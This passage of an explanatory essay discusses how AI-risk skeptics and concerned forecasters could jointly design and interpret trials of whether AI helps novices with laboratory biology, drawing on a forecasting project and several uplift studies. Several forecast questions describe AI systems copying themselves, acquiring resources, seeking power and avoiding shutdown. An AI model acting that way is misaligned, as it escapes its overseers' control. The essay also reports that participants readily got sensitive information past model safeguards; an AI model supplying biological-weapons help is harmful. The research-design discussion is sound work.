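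A consistent forecaster can't expect their forecast to rise or fall on average. Here, a 20% chance of falling 18.8 points balances an 80% chance of rising 4.7 points.

The next step is to turn these movements into an amount of information. The published values match a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a forecast *p* it is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest at a forecast of 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. The value of information is the entropy of the original forecast minus the average entropy of the two possible later forecasts. With logarithms to base 10, the entropy is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. The later average is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231, so the question's value of information is about 0.013. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole 0.244, so the question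 provides about 5% as much information as that.

The best available question had roughly this value for the median concerned participant and 9.5% of the maximum for the median skeptic. The person in the example expects to move by about 7.5 percentage points, up or down, which most people would call a substantial change of mind, so these percentages may sound smaller than they are. The institute used logarithms because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

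Many questions scored zero because learning the answer would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, includes the example of a skeptic with the alias Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that AI would play a major part in the costliest cyberattacks and that a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people by 2030, but her forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% either way. Several popular topics of debate also had no value for the median person in either camp, including whether American economic growth would average 4% or more up to 2030.

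### Questions that would narrow or widen the gap

A convergent crux is a question whose answer should, on average, reduce disagreement between two people, while a divergent crux should increase it. The institute measured disagreement by how much each person's expected accuracy would improve by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. It then compared their current disagreement with the average disagreement after a yes or a no. Because the two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, it weighted the answers using a compromise between their estimates.

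The best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar independent project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, for 121 pairs in total. One of the two versions of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, and the next most common choice was best for seven.

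Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, were the median pair on this question. Both names are aliases.

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15%, Yael put it at 31.5%, and the compromise was about 22%. Weighted by the compromise figure, the average gap after the answer is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale, their disagreement falls by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 points.

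A positive finding would push Yael and Blake further apart, because she would become much more worried and he hardly would. They would move closer if the evaluators found nothing, because Yael would relax a little. By her own estimates, she expects no change in her view on average. The gap is still expected to narrow because Blake thinks an alarming result is less likely than she does, and the compromise estimate takes his view into account. Two people who expected the same result would have little reason to think the answer would bring them closer.

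The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would not change that estimate in either case. Riley gave this a 20% chance of happening and Claire gave it 1%. The most likely outcome is therefore that the researchers stay worried, Riley becomes more worried, and the gap widens. The institute expected the pair's disagreement to grow by about 10%.

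### Why the camps looked for different evidence

For each camp, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Skeptics looked to superforecasters, and the concerned group looked to alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was more than simple deference, because if careful people you respect become worried, they have probably seen evidence that would worry you too. But when the other camp's experts change their minds, you may suspect that they have reasoned poorly again.

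Their other top questions reflected different uncertainties. Skeptics doubted that anything could kill every human and that AI systems would try to gain power, so they wanted to know whether technologies capable of causing extinction were on the way, and whether developers would have to shut down an expensive system because it had sought power. Many concerned participants already expected dangerous systems and were less sure whether anyone would learn to control them. If most careful thinkers accepted a theoretical solution to the control problem, the concerned group's median forecast would drop to 2%, while the skeptics' median would not change.

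Skeptics also said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than arguments. They distrusted predictions that depended on many steps, each of which could fail, and Blake argued that the world is usually more complicated than the theory. If evaluators found the dangerous capabilities in the METR question, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. Two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise it to 1.3%. Either forecast would still be far below the concerned group's.

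Skeptics seem to change their forecasts when a demonstration surprises them and comes close to real harm. The median forecaster in each group would not have changed their forecast in response to at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models adopting goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which might help them pursue almost any other aim. One skeptic had already reviewed such a paper and expected more, so would not be very surprised to see them. Another listed reasons to discount even a positive METR finding, including that the models might barely have the capabilities and that people would probably respond by improving safeguards.

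Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post disagreed about whether the skeptics' demand was fair. One suggested that the concerned camp relies on theory because it is predicting something that has never happened, while skeptics can point to history. Another replied that if an argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough. That reply has some force, but those records come from a different kind of question. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical events up to two years ahead, and that nobody has shown they can predict technology well over many decades.

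### How far the lesson carries over to an uplift trial

Some of the reasons forecasts moved so little in 2023 would not apply to an uplift trial. Events before 2030 provide only limited evidence about a catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics began with forecasts so low that they had little room to update. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that chance alone would put the current forecast above 0.1%. A trial can measure something far less remote, such as novices' success at a laboratory task, and can produce results within months, so each camp finds out whether its prediction was right.

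The camps may also start closer together on misuse than on AI acting by itself. In another part of the 2023 project, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, about 600 times the median skeptic's 0.02%. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. Skeptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being, higher than the concerned group's 2%. These forecasts covered misuse of every kind and came from small groups, so they don't show how far apart the camps are on biological misuse.

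But a fast result settles only the question the trial tested, and the camps could accept it and still disagree about the chance of an attack. Blake and Yael had this problem on a larger scale, since they could agree completely about what the evaluators had found and end up further apart on the risk. A trial helps with the dispute over risk only if its possible results would change at least one camp's estimate, and it helps most if the camps also expect different results. Organisers can easily check both conditions before recruiting participants by asking the camps for the same numbers as the 2023 project did.

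They would also need a result that neither camp can define to suit itself. Skeptics ignored the question about alignment researchers largely because it relied on the judgement of people they did not trust. Neutral-looking criteria can also cause problems, because two people who interpret them differently may give different forecasts even if they agree about AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on another forum found some of the definitions confusing, and thought one criterion was much harder than the rest because meeting it would require a human team of engineers.

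The project also gives reasons to doubt people's predictions about their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several then lowered them because policymakers had started paying attention. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider the two deadly AI events, their median forecast if those events happened was 37%. After about an hour on a slightly different version, it was 17%, lower than the group's starting point. Members of the same camp could even disagree about whether a result would make them more or less worried. A positive METR finding would worry some concerned participants more but reassure others because evaluators had caught the problem.

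Rosenberg and colleagues must wait until 2030 to compare most of these predicted reactions with people's actual reactions. Researchers running an uplift trial could make the comparison soon after they have results, while the same participants are still available to explain why their views did or did not change as they had expected.

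## The design choices the two camps would have to settle

Before collecting data, the two camps would have to agree on who takes part, what help each group gets, what participants must do, how long they have and what counts as success, because any of these choices can raise or lower the measured uplift.

The novice trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 is a good example because it is the largest public trial of its kind and the paper describes the design in enough detail for both camps to criticize it.

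### The novice laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

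The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and a list of supplies that included things they did not need. Two couriers shuffled the samples from both groups before passing them on, so the staff who judged them did not know which came from people with AI.

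The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it and five without.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

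None of these differences is statistically significant. The cell-growing result comes closest, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest loss, no effect and more than a doubling. The result lets skeptics conclude that AI did not give novices a virologist's skills, and concerned researchers that it probably helped a little.

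### Why other studies found larger gains

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Novices worked at a computer on problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

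Both studies gave participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between them. The most obvious difference is in what participants had to produce. At a computer, the participant only has to recognise a correct answer from the model and copy it down. In a laboratory, the participant also has to carry out the answer, notice when something has gone wrong and start again.

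Scoring probably matters as well. Someone who gets two of three questions right scores 67% on a test, but someone who completed two of the three core laboratory tasks counted as a failure. The participants differed too. Zhang and colleagues tested 10 people without a science background, who answered many questions over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience. Some of them had evaluated or prompted AI models for work before, so they may have been better at getting good answers.

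Some of the failures in the laboratory, however, had more to do with knowledge than practical skill. To assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments and supplies. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no better at asking for the correct ones, and the models often got them wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

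If AI did not improve laboratory success, a joint trial could help explain why by having the same participants answer written questions about each task before attempting it. If AI raised their written scores but not their laboratory success, the likely obstacle would be a lack of practical skill. If it raised neither, the problem would more likely be the AI's advice or how participants asked for it.

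*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that appears at first to show that AI helps in the laboratory too. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three with AI and two without.

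With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers wrote that the results were consistent with uplift and that a larger study would have to measure it. In its own summary, Los Alamos National Laboratory made the firmer claim that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills.

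### Who takes part

About four in five participants in the novice trial were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. A skeptic could say that they do better with a chatbot than the average person would, so the trial overstates the danger from the general public. A concerned researcher is more likely to expect a trial of beginners to miss much of what AI can do, because beginners can't easily recognise a wrong answer and may not know what to ask next.

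Some people think novices are the wrong people to test because past attackers often had training. They also argue that trained people can make use of a better model before beginners can, so a novice trial might detect the danger only after AI had been helping more capable people for some time. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that uplift may depend on how much users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields.

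The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they could. A country of 300 million would have about 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include only 0.2 on average. The experts would pose as great a risk as the novices only if each were at least 1,500 times as likely to succeed. That could easily be true if novices almost never succeed, so the reply depends on the success rate that a novice trial is meant to measure. The reply also ignores everyone in between, such as biology graduates who have never worked with viruses.

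Developers need to know about both groups. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, concerns people fairly similar to Active Site's participants, but a trial with students can't show whether a model has reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing world-leading specialists.

Expert trials are harder to run. Righetti points out in his essay for METR that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success in original research is difficult to define. Experts also differ from each other much more than beginners do. To account for this, each expert could do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and the teams could compare that person's results. Half would start with AI, so that practice did not always favour the same condition. Even then, people who learned something from the AI in the first task would take it into the second.

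A reasonable compromise would be to keep novices as the main group and add people who have laboratory training but no experience with viruses. The novice trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but nobody in it had much experience, so the camps can't use that finding to predict how AI would affect the added group.

The camps would also want to balance the two arms for ability. In the novice trial, five people in the internet group completed all the core tasks. Only one or two would have done so if success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, which suggests that a few able people were succeeding at everything. When so few finish, the result can depend on which group those people happen to be in. Hong and colleagues found that internet participants who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells,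 so organisers could test reasoning before assigning participants and divide the high scorers evenly between the arms.

Motivation is harder to imitate. The participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, and a risk-concerned researcher may think a determined attacker would try harder. Larger rewards for success would help, but the Los Alamos researchers warn that payment can attract people who approach the work differently and that it must never be large enough to be coercive.

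### What the control arm may use

A weaker control arm makes the same AI system look more useful. In the novice trial, the internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post on them or ask for help by email or messaging.

Skeptics have reason to object to those last restrictions. Someone without a chatbot can normally get similar help by asking a stranger online or writing to a biologist. Taking human help away from both groups therefore hurts the control arm more, and the measured uplift will be too high. A concerned researcher can answer that an attacker who wants to stay hidden can't ask many people for help. Also, if an expert solved the problem for participants in both groups, the trial would miss what AI can do for someone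 working alone.

The camps could satisfy both concerns by letting all participants send questions to a panel of biologists who reply after a delay, as people on a forum might. They would have to agree how quickly the panel replies and how much it may say. Alternatively, they could add an arm with the internet and a human adviser but no AI. If those participants did as well as the AI group, both camps would at least be interpreting the same result. The skeptics could say that a chatbot helps about as much as a knowledgeable friend, and the concerned camp could reply that few people have such a friend while almost anyone can use a chatbot.

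Organisers also have to keep AI out of the control arm, since any AI use there makes uplift look smaller. Four of the 76 internet participants admitted occasionally using AI for study help. Excluding them did not change any of the trial's conclusions, though others may have used AI without reporting it.

### How much help people get in using the AI

Elicitation is the training, prompting and tools used to get the best performance out of an AI system. Everyone in the novice trial received four hours of general training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The training covered image analysis and ways to deal with invented answers, but used no examples from the study's tasks.

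Participants used the models very unevenly. Some barely used them, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text). Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong in an experiment. The true share may be lower, because the count leaves out images sent to Claude, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all use.

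To a concerned researcher, these figures suggest that the trial measured the participants' inexperience with AI as well as the AI itself. Zhang and colleagues lend this some support, since the models in their study often did better alone than the novices using them. Righetti adds that other companies may need months after a model's release to build tools that make it more useful. A trial that starts right after release can't include those tools, so it may underestimate what people will soon be able to do.

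Skeptics may worry more about participants getting too much help. A good coach who is meant to teach people to use a chatbot could end up teaching them biology, and few real novices have a team of specialists preparing their tools. Skeptics can also point out that heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and neither were people who uploaded more images. This evidence is weak, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions and the estimates are imprecise.

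More elaborate tools do not always help either. The Los Alamos researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have.

The best answer is probably to add an arm, so that one AI group gets the ordinary short training and another gets several days of coaching and a ready-made assistant for laboratory work. Both camps would approve the teaching material beforehand to make sure it contained no help with the tasks, and the control arm would get the same number of hours of training in searching the internet. If the coached group did no better than the other AI group, poor training would be a much less convincing explanation for low uplift.

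The camps also have to decide whether the models in the trial should have their safeguards on. Skeptics may say that a trial without safeguards exaggerates what the public can get from these products. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. It seems sensible to leave the safeguards off in the main trial and test them separately, because what a model can do is a different question from how well its developer restricts it.

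### Which tasks stand in for the threat

The camps also have to agree on a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen. Active Site used a virus that can't reproduce by itself and is generally simpler to make than influenza. It also provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks.

A skeptic would expect all this to exaggerate the danger, since real attackers have to find equipment, obtain supplies and join the stages without supervision. A concerned researcher might expect some of the omissions to understate the danger. Planning and finding supplies depend heavily on information, so a chatbot may be most useful in the stages the trial left out.

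The concerned camp also disputes how difficult the substitute should be. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, failure at a long and demanding procedure offers little reassurance. Both camps have to account for the trial's results. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing human cells, a task often assumed to need skills learned from a mentor, but most participants failed at the next two core tasks, with or without AI.

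A task's difficulty also affects what a trial can detect. If most people can do the task without AI, there is little room for improvement. Los Alamos had this problem, as three of the five participants in the internet group finished, though experts had helped. If hardly anyone can do the task even with AI, the groups will look alike, as happened in Active Site's trial. The Los Alamos researchers suggest choosing a task that fits the threat and then adjusting its difficulty, for instance by allowing less time or leaving out some supplies.

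They also recommend writing down the imagined attacker's skills, aims and resources before choosing any task. This would especially help the two camps, because arguments about whether a task is realistic are often about which attacker it should represent, and a lone beginner and a well-funded group need different tests.

They also suggest dividing the work into stages that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. In the novice trial, participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so the virus result partly reflects how well they did at growing cells. Organisers could record each person's failure for the primary endpoint and then supply a working sample for the next stage. Skeptics would keep their test of the whole sequence, and the concerned camp would find out whether AI helps with the later stages. A confidential written exercise could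 cover planning, which nobody can safely test by having people do it.

### How long people get

Although eight weeks is long for an experiment, it gives participants little time to learn a trade. They also could not study the tasks outside their sessions. Active Site did not release the RNA task until session 23, which left 17 sessions for it and may be one reason so few people succeeded.

The concerned camp would expect a short trial to underestimate uplift, because an attacker could work for months, study at night, and might eventually finish if AI had helped them past the early obstacles. Skeptics can argue that a deadline exaggerates uplift. If AI mainly helps people work faster, it will look decisive when the trial ends, even though the internet group would have caught up a few weeks later.

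The trial showed a clear gain in speed only for growing cells, and the AI group was still ahead on that task at the end, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted. The camps could choose one date for the primary endpoint and then let everyone continue for an agreed number of weeks. If the internet group catches up, AI saved time. If the gap stays or grows, AI enabled some people to do work they could not otherwise have done, at least within the longer period. The organisers would have to pay participants well enough to stay, because comparing only those who chose to continue would be much less reliable.

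Time limits also affect comparisons with experts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a claim that novices with AI outperformed them is fair only if the novices worked under similar limits.

### Whether partial progress counts

On the primary endpoint, 144 of the 153 novices failed, and the trial scored someone who gave up in the first week the same as someone who failed at the last step. AI looks more helpful when completed steps are counted instead. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its own summary.) Hong and colleagues' model gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

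Skeptics can reply that almost making a virus is different from making one. They can also fairly say that the 21 steps are not independent evidence, because a group that is ahead early in a task will usually still be ahead a step later. Active Site had also registered one halfway goal for each task in advance. The AI group did slightly worse on the goal for producing a virus, though it did better on the goals for the other tasks.

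The concerned camp's best reason for counting progress is that a real attacker can keep trying. The camps could use the extra weeks suggested above to test whether people who were further along at the deadline finish more often afterwards. If they do, progress would be a good sign of eventual success, and skeptics would have less reason to ignore it. Completion could remain the primary endpoint, alongside a progress score whose steps and weights both sides agreed on beforehand.

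The Los Alamos researchers would go further and drop formal tests of whether uplift occurred, which they think make little sense for this kind of study. They would rather describe in detail how people use AI and what mistakes they make. That would help explain any result, and it might have shown much sooner that bad advice was holding people back. But without an agreed test, each camp could pick the details that supported its view.

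Both sides should also settle whose results to include. In the novice trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. With everyone included, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded at growing cells. Among regular attenders, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. A concerned researcher may prefer the second comparison because attackers are unlikely to quit after a week. A skeptic will prefer the first because leaving people out can undo the balance that random assignment created. The skeptic will add that the researchers tested only for a benefit from AI and did not adjust for examining several tasks. The safest choice is to judge the trial on everyone's results and report the regular attenders separately.

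### Which models to test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models. The closest work is SecureBio and RAND's review of the transcripts from the 2025 trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the participants received. In its illustrated example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, and a 2026 model gets both right.

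This supports the concerned camp's view that the 2025 result is already out of date, particularly for assembling DNA. Skeptics can answer that no published trial has yet had novices try to follow the better advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) has the same gap. It introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, which, like other benchmarks, can show that models are improving but not how much a beginner would gain.

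The available models also change during a trial. The novices gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the AI group's result reflects more than one set of models. Updating is realistic, and a concerned researcher would want participants to have the best model available. But to measure what a particular model adds, the camps would have to give participants the same models throughout.

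The two camps may also disagree about what to compare a new model with. Skeptics can argue that chatbots are now so common that it should be compared with the ones people already have. The concerned camp can reply that small steps add up. If five successive models each multiplied the success rate by 1.2, together they would multiply it by about 2.5, though no single comparison would look alarming. A three-arm trial could make both comparisons by giving one group no AI, another an older model and the third the newest one. If the older model came from 2025, the trial would also show how much uplift had changed since then.

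The camps could not fund every arm proposed here. A trial with a control arm, an ordinary AI arm, a coached arm, an older-model arm and a human-adviser arm would need about 380 novices, at about 76 per arm, before adding anyone with laboratory training. Each side could choose one extra arm, much as the 2001 rules for adversarial collaboration allow each side one further experiment. Both sides could also predict the result for every proposed arm and fund the arms where their predictions differ most.

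## Writing down in advance which results would change minds

Once the two camps have agreed on a design, each can write down what it expects to happen and how far each possible result would change its estimates. These statements have to be specific. In the novice trial, four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks. Depending on how the camps had worded their predictions, that result could be overwhelming evidence against uplift or hardly any evidence at all.

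### What forecasters expected from the novice trial

The closest real case is a survey. In August 2025, while the novice trial was under way, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2023 project on AI risk. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results and to estimate the risk of a serious outbreak. Three months later it surveyed them again, after they had learned the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the primary endpoint, success at all three core tasks:

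| | Internet only | Internet and AI | AI rate divided by internet rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists on both rates. Most respondents overestimated the novices, with or without AI, and the virologists were furthest off despite knowing laboratory work best. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues think forecasting skill may help more here than knowledge of the subject, but they warn against concluding much from one noisy result.

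Which group predicted uplift best depends on the measure. The last column divides one median by the other, and the virologists came closest to the observed ratio because they expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, even though they badly misjudged how hard the tasks were. In percentage points, the superforecasters were again closest, with an expected gain of 8 points against the virologists' 10.

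### How the result changed their view of the risk

Respondents also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

Of the 77 respondents, 65 answered the second survey. After learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, or one fewer such outbreak every thousand years.

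Some of the 30 people who did not move may have had little reason to, because they had expected a result like this one or think trained attackers are the real danger. But surprise does not seem to explain who moved. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 respondents with the most accurate forecasts of the trial, who should have been the least surprised by it. Six of them (40%) lowered their risk estimates, the same share as in the whole group. With only 15 people, the match could be a coincidence.

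The institute also asked respondents how they would react to a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would rise to 1.3%. Respondents therefore thought the trial was relevant to the risk but expected risk to grow much more slowly than laboratory success.

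They also thought such results unlikely, even though many had promised to change their minds substantially in response. After seeing the 2025 result, the median respondent predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

Respondents' risk estimates were much closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But by then respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved their estimates closer to the group's simply to conform.

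The survey fell short of an adversarial collaboration in several ways. The institute grouped respondents by expertise, not by camp, so the published results cannot show whether the views of skeptical and concerned researchers converged. It could partly fix this by regrouping the existing answers by each person's first estimate of the risk. The respondents also had no part in designing the trial, so anyone who disliked the result could still blame the design. They had not agreed on how much uplift would matter or what a finding of no significant difference would mean.

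Because neither side had committed to an interpretation beforehand, the result was open to two reasonable readings. Rodriguez and colleagues describe how some people took it as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the barrier, while others took it as a sign that mid-2025 models were too weak to help.

### What a usable statement contains

Each camp should predict the difference AI will make and, separately, how well the control arm will do. The novice trial shows why the control arm needs its own forecast. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 53% of the control arm (the internet group) would succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing a virus. The actual figures were 55%, 18% and 12%.

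The camps should attach probabilities to ranges of results instead of predicting a single number, because two researchers who both predict a doubling may differ greatly in how sure they are. A concerned researcher might give a 50% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate, a 30% chance of a smaller gain and a 20% chance of no gain.

The statement must also cover changes to the trial. Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to realistically reach the first target. They also replaced their registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. They made both changes before learning which participants had used AI, so neither could favour a side. But forecasts made for the original target do not apply to the new one. The camps could agree to revise their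 predictions after any such change, as long as nobody has yet seen the results by group.

Unless the camps agree in advance on the smallest effect that matters, one can call a small effect important while the other calls it trivial, as happened in the study of political rigidity. Suppose they agree that AI matters if it at least doubles novices' success. They could then look at the trial's confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole range is above 2, the uplift is large enough to matter. If it is all below 2, the uplift is too small, and if it includes 2, the trial is inconclusive.

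For the primary endpoint of the novice trial, this range was 0.24 to 2.62. That result is inconclusive if the threshold is 2, but counts as a finding that uplift is too small to matter if the threshold is 3. The camps therefore need to choose the threshold before they see the data.

The teams can base the threshold on how much they think uplift would raise the risk. On the survey's median figures, fivefold uplift would add 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk, or about one extra catastrophe every 250 years. Someone who finds that intolerable should set the threshold well below fivefold, while someone else may accept the same forecast but think AI's benefits to medicine outweigh the added risk. The teams could handle this disagreement about values by reporting the result against two thresholds.

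Before the trial, both teams need to write down what they would conclude from clearly large uplift, clearly small uplift, and an inconclusive result. They should also say what evidence would show why AI did or did not help, and how they would measure it.

In the DNA task, the apparent obstacle depended on how participants' choices of materials were coded. In the original coding, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials and 56 asked for the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task, which makes hands-on skill look like the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues then read the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested both correct and incorrect DNA fragments and then used the incorrect ones. By their count, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. If the 12 who finished were all among those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was about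 41%. The new coding could therefore have turned a win into a loss for a camp that had written in advance, "if people choose correctly but still fail, skill is the barrier."

Each person should state in advance, as a number, how much a given result would change their belief. Two people can work out consistent numbers by agreeing on how reliable the trial is.

Suppose a concerned researcher is 80% sure that AI at least doubles novices' success, and a skeptic is 20% sure. They agree that if AI does this, the trial has a 45% chance of showing it clearly, a 45% chance of being inconclusive and a 10% chance of wrongly pointing the other way. If AI does not, the chances are 5% for a false alarm, 45% for an inconclusive result and 50% for a correct negative. Their estimates should then change as follows:

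| Result | Concerned researcher (starts at 80%) | Skeptic (starts at 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly at least doubled | 97% | 69% |
| Inconclusive | 80% | 20% |
| Clearly less than doubled | 44% | 5% |

For example, the concerned researcher gives a 0.8 × 0.10 = 8% chance to a misleading negative and a 0.2 × 0.50 = 10% chance to a correct one. A negative result would leave the researcher 8/18, or 44%, sure of a doubling. Neither person has to concede entirely, but any clear result narrows the 60-point gap between them, to 28 points if it shows large uplift and 39 if it is negative.

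The inconclusive result would not change anyone's mind in this example because it is equally likely whether or not AI doubles the success rate. In practice, it would usually favour one side slightly. The teams should also give a second set of estimates for the risk of an outbreak.

### One result, three sets of odds

People usually compare two predictions by how probable each made the actual result. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far people should change their confidence. Someone who starts out 80% confident in one prediction has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. If the result was four times as probable under the opposing prediction, those odds become even.

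Imagine that the two camps had borrowed their predictions from the survey. The concerned camp expects 27% of people with AI to succeed. The skeptics expect 12%, the median forecast for people without AI, because they think AI will add nothing. In the actual trial 4 of 77 people with AI succeeded and 73 failed, so the likelihood ratio is:

(0.12 / 0.27)⁴ × (0.88 / 0.73)⁷³ ≈ 0.039 × 841,000 ≈ 32,800

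The odds are about 33,000 to 1 against the uplift prediction, but the calculation doesn't use the control arm. The odds would be the same if nobody without AI had succeeded, a result that would have made AI look very useful. The concerned camp's prediction failed mainly because the tasks were harder than either camp had expected. The skeptics' forecast of 12% was also poor. It implied about nine successes, and a group with that success rate would produce four or fewer only about 4% of the time. It did better than the concerned camp's 27% because that forecast implied about 21 successes, which was even further from the result.

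Now suppose the camps had predicted a ratio. The concerned camp says AI will multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is 27% divided by 12%, and the skeptics say it will make no difference. If the true rate without AI is the observed 6.6%, the predictions for the AI group become 14.85% and 6.6%:

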